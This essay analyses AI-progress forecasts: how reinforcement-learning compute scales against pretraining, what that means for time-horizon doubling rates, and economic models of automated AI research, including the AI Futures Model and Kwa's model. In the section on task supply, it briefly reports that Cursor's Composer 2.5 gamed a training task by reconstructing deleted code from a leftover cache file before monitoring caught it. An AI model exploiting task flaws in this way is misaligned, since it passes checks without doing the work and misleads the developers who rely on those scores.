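Companies first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. They then use reinforcement learning (RL) to train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each problem 16 times and compared each attempt's score with the average of the 16. The model learned nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeeded or all failed.

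Until about September 2024, most companies used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That month OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its successor, o3, came out four months after o1 and used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

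SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came entirely from later training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* reports that Ege Erdil expected AI progress to speed up in 2025, partly because companies were still spending so little on RL. Progress did speed up, which also supports the RL explanation.

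### Why the fast growth has to end

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for RL. It then increases its RL compute tenfold each year and leaves pretraining compute unchanged.

| Year | Pretraining | RL | Total | Growth in total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |

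The first hundredfold increase in RL compute only doubles total training compute. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. From year 2, RL compute can therefore grow only about as fast as total training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts that growth at about fourfold a year.

RL compute takes longer to catch up if pretraining compute is growing too. If pretraining grows fourfold a year and RL tenfold, the gap shrinks by a factor of only 2.5 a year, and RL needs five years to catch up. But RL compute may have grown much faster. Epoch AI cites an estimate of tenfold growth every four months, which would close the same gap in ten months, though in September 2025 it thought this growth could not last much more than another year.

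Companies can postpone the limit by moving compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax.

### How much RL compute companies use

Leading companies rarely publish their RL compute, so the available figures come from a mixture of disclosures and outside estimates.

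| Model | RL compute as a share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 100% |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Over 100%, counting all later training |

Epoch AI estimated the figures for Phi-4, Llama-Nemotron and R1. The first two models learned from examples of reasoning that other models had written, so their figures are weak evidence of how much RL it takes to advance the frontier. The R1-Zero figure, which Khatri and colleagues take from DeepSeek's paper, is a comparison of chip hours instead of FLOP.

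The Grok 4 figure comes from a chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford discusses it in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, and thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached the same point but were probably close.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) gives the clearest disclosure. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, increased RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and the model's scores on an internal coding benchmark kept rising. Cursor gave no absolute amounts of compute. Its ratio may not be typical, because a company that starts from someone else's pretrained model, as Cursor did for its later Composer 2 and 2.5, can put most of its own budget into later training.

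A company that pays for both pretraining and RL may prefer to keep RL below half of the total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used very small models to look for the best way to divide a fixed budget between the two. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found that pretraining should get the largest share, and that the best RL share first rises with the budget and then falls. If frontier models behave the same way, RL compute would stop growing quickly before it overtook pretraining compute. But neither result comes from models anywhere near frontier size.

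### What more RL compute buys

Ord estimated the returns to RL from OpenAI's published charts for o1, which plot scores on AIME, a maths competition, against RL compute and against inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer questions). A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20% to 80%. OpenAI's chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

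Ord then used two earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. Combining the ratios, he concluded that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the step between GPT generations. Early RL was still worthwhile because it cost so little. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 added less than a tenth to the total cost of training.

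Even with such poor returns, growth in RL compute could explain the faster trend. By Ord's ratio, a tenfold increase in RL compute is equivalent to about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, a year's growth would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured on the Llama and Qwen models, this would add 1.5 horizon doublings a year. Combined with the 1.8 doublings a year in the trend from 2019 to early 2025, that gives a doubling time of 3.7 months.

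That estimate is probably too fast, because the rest of training compute grew slowly during this period. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Allowing for this lengthens the estimate to about 4.5 months, which is still close to the measured trend.

By the same calculation, if pretraining and RL compute both grow fourfold a year after RL catches up, the horizon doubles about 2.1 times a year, or once every six months. The proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues gives the same doubling time for fourfold growth in compute. This is faster than the long-run trend because RL still contributes.

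Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's data are too limited for firm conclusions, because he read the slopes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its compute axis. Epoch AI also thinks that RL methods and training problems have probably improved since o1 and o3, and that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was cheap. The November 2025 paper version of Ord's analysis, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a labelled copy of the chart that confirms the hundredfold range, but the other objections still apply.

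Its example is Khatri and colleagues' training method, ScaleRL. ScaleRL's scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute as those of an older method, GRPO, but the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3. If RL returns were twice as high as Ord estimated, the doubling time after RL catches up would be about five months instead of six, so better returns alone would not restore a four-month doubling time.

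Khatri and colleagues ran the largest published study of RL scaling, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute C increases:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain from R₀ to A. B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to the value for ScaleRL, a run makes 90% of that gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing for the same model and problems.

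Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and accurately predicted the model's performance over the next 50,000.

A company can raise the ceiling, however. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one test, and letting the model write longer answers also raised it. A larger model outperformed the main test model using a sixth of the RL compute. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* similarly reports that better pretraining improves RL results. Progress can therefore continue even though each run levels off, particularly if companies resume rapid growth in pretraining. But Khatri and colleagues mostly tested short maths problems, so their results don't show what happens with tasks that take people days.

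Some of the gain from RL comes from models writing more before they answer, which makes them more expensive to run. This matters for forecasts that require an agent to cost no more than a human. Ord points out that early reasoning models needed about 30 times as much inference compute for their headline results. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year, so an agent that is too expensive at release may become competitive within a year or two.

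### The supply of problems and the cost of longer tasks

More compute for RL is useful only if the model has suitable problems to practise on. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that the model began to solve most of its training problems. Cursor then chose and created harder ones, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. For some of these tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests.

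Automatic task creation also gives models more opportunities to cheat. In one case, Composer 2.5 used a leftover cache file to reconstruct deleted code. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools, but a company that missed such cases would be training its model to exploit mistakes in the tasks.

Companies can pay for better RL environments, which are training tasks packaged with the software and scoring they need. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. Spending is less clearly a solution for work that no program can score, and Epoch AI considers it highly uncertain how well training on maths and code carries over to such work.

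Longer tasks also take more compute per attempt. At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon grows eightfold a year. If the compute for one attempt rises in proportion to the length of the task, a company whose RL compute grows fourfold a year can run only half as many attempts at horizon-length tasks as it could the year before. With tenfold growth, it could run slightly more. Better software efficiency would offset some of the increase in compute per attempt, and a company can train on shorter tasks if the skills carry over to longer ones.

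The model may also learn less from each long attempt. Cursor says its models' attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and that a single score at the end gives little indication of which decision was wrong. It therefore inserts a hint at the point of a mistake and trains the model to act without the hint as it would with it. Methods like this could extend RL to longer tasks. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Futures Project, considers it plausible that scaled-up versions of current systems, trained on far more varied and much longer tasks, could automate nearly all of AI research.

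### The predicted slowdown and the record of 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected growth to return towards its long-run rate "starting about now", or whenever RL accounted for most training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Earlier in 2025, Kwa and colleagues had raised the similar possibility that training models to act as agents had produced a one-off gain from easy improvements. But they thought such training was more likely to keep growth above its 2019–2024 rate.

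The slowdown did not appear when expected. According to AI Futures Project, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had all continued the fast trend by April 2026. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time and Lifland cut his to 4.5 months. METR's November update also shows no sign of a slowdown, with a reported doubling time of 3.6 months.

This is weaker evidence against an early slowdown than it appears. If the doubling time had lengthened from four months to 207 days in January 2026, the horizon in November would have been about half as long as on the four-month trend. A difference of that size is within METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, so such a slowdown could be hard to detect for most of a year.

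The record also doesn't rule out the RL explanation. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether RL made up most of their training compute by 2026. In the November version of his paper, Ord allowed for "another jump or two" from using 10 or 100 times as much RL before cheap scaling ended. Fast growth throughout 2026 is consistent with that.

Growth in compute spending suggests how fast RL compute can grow afterwards. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put that growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If compute per dollar also improves by 30% a year, their total compute grows about four- to fivefold a year. RL compute could grow at that rate for as long as spending keeps rising this fast, but it could not keep growing tenfold every few months.

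### What to change in a forecast

The evidence supports starting with a doubling time of about four months and limiting how long that rate lasts. A slower starting rate would conflict with the 2026 measurements. A forecaster who chose a slower starting rate because of limits on reinforcement-learning compute, then added a later slowdown for the same reason, would count those limits twice.

The table applies this to the running example. The horizon doubles every four months until the date in the first column, then either every six months (the estimate above) or every 207 days (the rate from 2019 to early 2025).

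| Four-month doublings end | One work-year if doublings then take 6 months | One work-year if doublings then take 207 days |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | October 2030 | April 2031 |
| November 2027 | April 2030 | July 2030 |
| November 2028 | October 2029 | November 2029 |
| After the target is reached | June 2029 | June 2029 |

Each additional year of fast growth brings the date forward by six to eight months. If RL compute now grows tenfold a year, Ord's one or two further jumps would be used up between late 2026 and late 2027. The example would then reach one work-year between April 2030 and April 2031, 10 to 22 months later than on the straight line. New training methods or a return to rapid growth in pretraining could extend the fast period, so a forecaster should also give some weight to the last two rows.

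While RL was a small part of training, a tenfold increase in RL compute hardly changed the total, so a hybrid model that tracks only total training compute would count most of the resulting gain as software progress. Extending that rate of software progress assumes that the one-off expansion of RL can continue indefinitely. It would be better to track pretraining and RL compute separately, or to lower the growth rate of software efficiency from the date when RL compute is expected to catch up with pretraining compute.

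## Modelling research labour, experiment compute and diminishing returns

A forecaster who expects growth in compute to slow needs a production function, which is a rule for how much software progress a given amount of research produces. Whitfill and colleagues used one in which experiment compute is the only input. The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model also include researchers, which requires an assumption about how far researchers can make up for missing compute.

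### How software gains get harder to find

These models start from a formula that the economist Chad Jones developed for whole economies:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

S is software efficiency, dS/dt is the rate at which it rises, and R is research effort, which combines labour and experiment compute. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, R / S^β. The exponent β plays the same role as in Whitfill and colleagues' equation. When β is 0, constant research effort produces the same percentage growth every year. When β is 1, research effort has to double each time S doubles to keep the growth rate constant, and when β is 0.5, it has to rise by 41%.

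Suppose β is 0.5 and software efficiency, S, grows fivefold a year. Research effort must then grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. If effort stopped growing, S would rise 3.3-fold in the first year, 2.1-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third.

The AI 2027 timelines model left out these diminishing returns. As AI Futures Project explains, the model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, the growth rate of software efficiency would also double permanently. The group had not realised it was making this assumption.

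Under the Jones law, the gain from a sudden increase in R is limited. While growth is steady, S^β rises in proportion to R. With β = 0.5, if R suddenly doubles and then keeps growing at its earlier rate, S^0.5 eventually becomes twice what it would have been, and S four times. If S grows fivefold a year, a factor of four equals log 4 / log 5 = 0.86 years of progress, so the company gets about ten months ahead of its old path and stays there.

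| Years after research effort doubles | S relative to the old path, Jones law | Lead in years | S relative to the old path if the growth rate doubles for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 0.55 | 5 times |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 0.73 | 25 times |
| 3 | 3.7 times | 0.80 | 125 times |
| 5 | 3.9 times | 0.85 | 3,125 times |
| Eventually | 4 times | 0.86 | No limit |

The growth rate does double at first, but after a year it is only 29% above normal, and after two years 11%.

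In the running example, software efficiency grows fourfold a year and training compute threefold. If research effort doubled in May 2026 and β were 0.5, the time horizon would reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2028, about six months earlier than without the doubling. Under the AI 2027 assumption, it would reach 2,000 hours in May 2028, 13 months earlier than without the doubling.

AI Futures Project moved its date for the superhuman coder by five years, and it attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI's help with research. This correction accounts for part of the two years. The rest comes from lower estimates of how much AI helps before it reaches that milestone.

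### Combining labour and experiment compute

The simplest way to combine the two inputs is the Cobb–Douglas form:

R = K^a × L^(1−a)

K is experiment compute, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Raising compute by 1% raises research effort by about a%. If a is one half, a company that lost half its experiment compute could maintain its research effort by doubling its labour, however little compute it had left.

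A more general form has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

R = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits the result, so if compute stays at 1, research effort never exceeds a^(1/ρ), however much labour grows. When ρ is above 0, the inputs are substitutes, and more labour alone can raise research effort without limit.

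The table shows research effort when compute stays fixed and labour grows, with equal weights (a = 0.5) and both inputs starting at 1.

| Labour | ρ = 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | ρ = −0.155 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 13 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 43 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 88 | 5.7 | 1.4 |

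The first three columns differ little with ten times the labour, but by a factor of almost 200 with a million times the labour. A rough estimate of ρ is therefore enough while AI adds modestly to a company's workforce, but not once AI supplies most of the labour.

### The AI Futures Model's choices

A reader's summary of the model, posted under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), sets out how it calculates research effort:

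1. It combines the labour on different coding tasks with a ρ of −2, so abundant labour on some tasks makes up only slightly for scarce labour on others.
2. It raises total coding labour to the power 0.5, because people or agents working in parallel wait for each other and duplicate work.
3. It raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, because additional compute also brings diminishing returns.
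4. It combines the results of steps 2 and 3 with a ρ of −0.155. The output is experiment throughput.
5. It multiplies experiment throughput by research taste.

The exponent of 0.5 means that 100 times as many coders are worth ten times the labour. Lifland assumed the same when he treated coders who work 30 times faster as equivalent to 900 times as many coders.

If labour and compute have equal weights in step 4, ten times the coding labour raises experiment throughput 1.7-fold, and ten times the experiment compute doubles it. A company that increased both tenfold would raise throughput only 3.7-fold.

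METR's simpler model differs on both kinds of substitution. It combines labour and compute with Cobb–Douglas, so a fixed supply of compute never caps progress, but it allows no substitution between tasks. If AI does 90% of the work almost instantly, people can focus on the remaining 10%, and labour becomes 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 times as productive. With a ρ of −2, coding labour would rise 32-fold instead, because the company also benefits from doing far more of the automated tasks. The exponent of 0.5 then reduces this gain to 5.6-fold.

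The AI Futures Model's values for labour and compute are based on judgement. Its builders estimated how research would respond in extreme cases, such as a tenfold cut in experiment compute or an unlimited supply of coding labour, and chose parameters to match. The summary gives their 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour as 2 to 201 times the current speed. With equal weights, that range would correspond to a ρ between −1 and −0.13.

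The reader also doubted that CES still works at such extremes, because very capable AI researchers might learn to run the same experiments on less compute. Lifland sees a related gap in the model, which does not allow for the possibility that a company with vast amounts of labour could move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

The model also assigns fixed shares of a company's compute to training, experiments and automated coders. One of its builders said they lacked the time to make it choose the best split at each moment and had expected the effect on the results to be small. He suspected that the split in the simulations isn't the best one. If so, the simulated company could make faster progress by moving compute between automated coders and experiments.

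### Estimating diminishing returns from OpenAI's growth

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried to estimate β from data. They raise research effort as a whole to a power λ, the penalty for working in parallel. If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the Jones law then implies:

λ/β = g_S / (ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_L)

The g terms are growth rates, and ε is the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. The top of the fraction is the growth rate of software efficiency, and the bottom is the growth rate of research inputs.

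They estimated that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI's compute spending grew 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold and its software efficiency threefold. They set ε at 0.67, reasoning that in a competitive market it should equal compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff and including their equity raises the share to about 75%, and they used the average of the two figures.

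The formula then gives the λ/β of about 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used. The data determine only this ratio, so β depends on the value assumed for λ. If λ is 0.5, β is about 0.52, close to the value in the worked example, and if λ is 1, β is about 1.05.

Whether λ/β exceeds 1 matters most once AI does the research. If AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency and nothing else holds research back, a ratio above 1 means software progress keeps speeding up. But Ho and Whitfill point out that experiment compute may not grow as fast as AI labour. In a Cobb–Douglas model with fixed compute, the ratio must be multiplied by labour's share, which is about one third, so a ratio of 0.95 becomes 0.32.

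They also measured research effort by the number of published papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI. Dividing these by three also leaves them all below 1.

These estimates are very uncertain, and Ho and Whitfill think the underlying data are poor. Paper counts for one field miss ideas from others, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out the academic research it draws on. Academic inputs probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise λ/β. Researchers have only an average growth rate for software efficiency, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume it was constant. If efficiency grew fourfold a year instead of threefold, λ/β would be 1.2 instead of 0.95.

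The Jones law may fail when research progresses very quickly. Jones intended it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts enormous progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much a sudden rise in effort can achieve, but Ho and Whitfill say this version is harder to estimate.

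### Estimating how well labour replaces compute

Economists usually describe substitution with σ, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). It is 1 for Cobb–Douglas, above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Researchers can estimate σ from companies' choices, because a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ% when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

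In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more compute per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute.

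Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, replacing research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. They did this because researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, and those tests take more compute as models grow. If research and training compute both triple, the company can run only as many of these experiments as before. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without adding experiments does not increase research output.

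| Data used | σ with research compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they use the different method for compute prices, although they describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results. The lower estimate makes labour and compute complements, so even the finding that labour replaces raw compute depends on how they priced the compute. It is also close to the AI Futures Model's σ of 0.87.

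The data have bigger problems. Each observation is one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they say the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the close fit (R² = 0.98) is little evidence that the regression is right.

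Research compute may be much larger than that. In Whitfill and colleagues' time-horizon paper, training takes one-tenth of R&D compute, which would make the rest nine times as large as training compute. Either ratio gives the same σ if it stays constant, but σ would differ if the ratio changed during the decade.

### Davidson's case against a tight compute limit

Epoch AI has argued that compute could stop a software-only singularity early, and used a ρ of about −0.4 from American manufacturing as an illustration. With equal weights, even unlimited labour could then make progress no more than about six times as fast. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, reports that estimates from across the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply maximum speeds of roughly 2 to 100 times the current one. He gives several reasons to expect a ρ closer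 to zero in AI research:

- **The economic estimates cover small changes.** They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousandfold.
- **Companies reorganise.** Labour replaces capital more easily over long periods, when companies have time to change how they work. Fast AI researchers might make those changes in days or weeks.
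- **AI workers would be smarter and faster as well as more numerous.** Economic estimates measure only the effect of more workers.
- **Better software makes experiments cheaper.** When software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.
- **A low maximum speed is implausible.** Unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process. He finds a maximum below ten times the current speed implausible.

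He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute is unlikely to hold back the early stages of a software-only singularity. But the exact value within that range matters fairly early. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research about tenfold at −0.2 and 32-fold at 0.

A commenter on Davidson's post argued from history that compute and labour are not strong complements. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour has grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would by now be so severe a bottleneck that more compute would hardly help, and companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper. Neither seems to have happened. Davidson found this a compelling argument against the simple version of the compute limit.

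It is less effective against the version with near-frontier experiments, because the number of such experiments has changed much less than raw compute. Davidson replies that training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments fell over the decade, but algorithmic progress didn't slow. Another commenter objected that this may not be true within a single company, which could have kept running hundreds of small experiments for each model it trained.

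The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with compute, so a company that tested it only on tiny models would have underestimated it.

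Work from late 2026 has not settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on compute limits as mixed. It suggests that software alone can't produce runaway progress if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible bottlenecks, including data and the compute needed to run the AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiment compute and studies only how AI labour replaces human labour.

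Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments instead of further statistical analysis of the same data. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much software progress they make, or test how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Testing at the largest scale would require enough compute for a frontier training run, so few organisations could do it.

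### Which parameters move the date

The weakness of this evidence affects the date of the automated coder (AC) less than the speed of progress afterwards, which is mainly where the effects of less experiment compute and of unlimited coding labour matter. According to the summary under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the AC date is most sensitive to how superexponential the horizon trend is, the present doubling time and the horizon that AC requires.

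β has a similarly small effect in the running example. If research effort doubles in May 2026, the forecast date for the 2,000-hour horizon is March 2029 with a β of 1 and about October 2028 with a β of 0.25. This fourfold difference in β moves the date by five months, while making each horizon doubling 10% quicker than the last moves it by a year.

Leaving out a mechanism, as the AI 2027 model did with experiment compute, causes a larger forecast error than getting its parameters somewhat wrong. A forecaster predicting AC can reasonably assume β is near 0.5 and ρ is slightly below zero, and put more work into the horizon trend. Forecasts of what happens after AC need wide ranges for both parameters, because AI could by then have multiplied research labour a thousandfold or more.

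## Adding the speed-up from AI's own work on AI research

As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the research tasks, which raises research effort and so adds to effective compute. How much this loop speeds up progress depends mainly on the tasks that people still have to do.

### Why the remaining human tasks set the pace

If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly, people can spend all their time on the rest, so effective labour grows by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − f).

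Research effort grows by less than labour does, because experiments also need compute. METR's simpler model raises labour to a power α, which is about 0.21 at the middle of its ranges. The last column of the table uses that value and keeps compute fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | Labour, at most | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.6 times |

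Raising f, the share of work that is automated, from 90% to 99% multiplies labour by ten, as much as automating the first 90% did. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of f, because AI also writes a lot of low-value code that no engineer would otherwise have written.

*My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that if AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress becomes only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speed-up is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. The rest comes from more training compute and data.

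### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa's model consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_half))

The first equation is the Jones law, with research effort made up of human labour L and compute C. AI labour doesn't appear separately because Kwa assumes AI does its share so quickly that only the human tasks take time. The second equation gives the share of tasks AI can do. E_half is the effective compute at which that share is one half, and v sets how quickly the share rises from there.

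Each time effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v), the share rises one step along an S-shaped curve, from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and then just over 99%. Kwa chose this shape because he expects each gain in capability to automate a constant fraction of the remaining work.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25–50% |
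| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Total returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Difficulty of finding further software gains, β | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. The range for 1/v is especially wide, and it means that one step along the curve could require multiplying effective compute by anywhere from 4.5 to 67.

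He deliberately chose three cautious assumptions. Software efficiency starts from a fixed growth rate instead of a superexponential time-horizon trend. AI never reaches 100% automation, whereas the AI Futures Model allows it to automate all coding. Extra output on automated tasks can't make up for slow progress on tasks humans still do. The Cobb–Douglas form makes the dates earlier, but METR's note argues that this matters little here because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold.

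The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. The date depends most on β and 1/v. Setting β to 0.9 moves it to about 2034, and Kwa says pushing it past 2036 would require both a high β and slow automation. Labour's share of the returns has a modest effect.

Solving the equations with every range at its midpoint gives 99% automation in early 2033. If AI's contribution to research stayed at its January 2026 level, the same capability would arrive in late 2033, so the feedback loop brings the date forward by only about nine months. Most of the progress comes from growth in compute and staff, because a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort only 2.6-fold and each further software gain is harder to find.

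### Whether the model is too confident

Lifland replied that the model seemed "implausibly confident" in 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output.

Part of the reason is that the simulations draw each input independently from its range, so a slow value for one usually comes with faster values for others. If β, 1/v and the starting share all take their slowest values and the other inputs stay at their midpoints, 99% automation arrives in the mid-2040s, but random draws almost never produce that combination. The paths for staff and compute are the same in every simulation, and none includes an early end to the growth in chip supply, although Kwa says a slowdown in compute and hiring could contribute to a delay in automation.

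Kwa and Lifland also disagreed about whether uplift, the speed-up from using AI, is a better basis for forecasts than the time horizon. Kwa argued that even rough estimates of uplift rule out some very late dates. For example, if AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, automation is rising too quickly to fit a forecast of 2049. Lifland answered that there is very little evidence about current uplift or its trend, and that nobody has established that automation follows the assumed S-shaped curve. They agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better basis by the end of 2026.

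### From automated coder to superhuman AI researcher

Unlike Kwa's model, the AI Futures Model separates coding from research taste. Taste becomes the main source of acceleration once an automated coder (AC) exists, because a company with unlimited coding labour still has to choose which experiments to run with its compute. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must make those choices as well as the best human.

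In the model, research effort is experiment throughput multiplied by taste. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher better than 99.9% of others has a taste of 3.7. A company with a taste of 3.7 therefore makes as much progress as one with median taste and 3.7 times the throughput. Human taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.5.

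AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across its human and AI researchers. That average rises slowly at first, because replacing the weakest researchers changes it little.

| AI's taste | Multiple of the median researcher | Company's average taste compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median human | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1.5 | 1.5 times |
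| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3 | 2.1 times |
| Better than 99.9% of researchers | 3.7 | 3.4 times |

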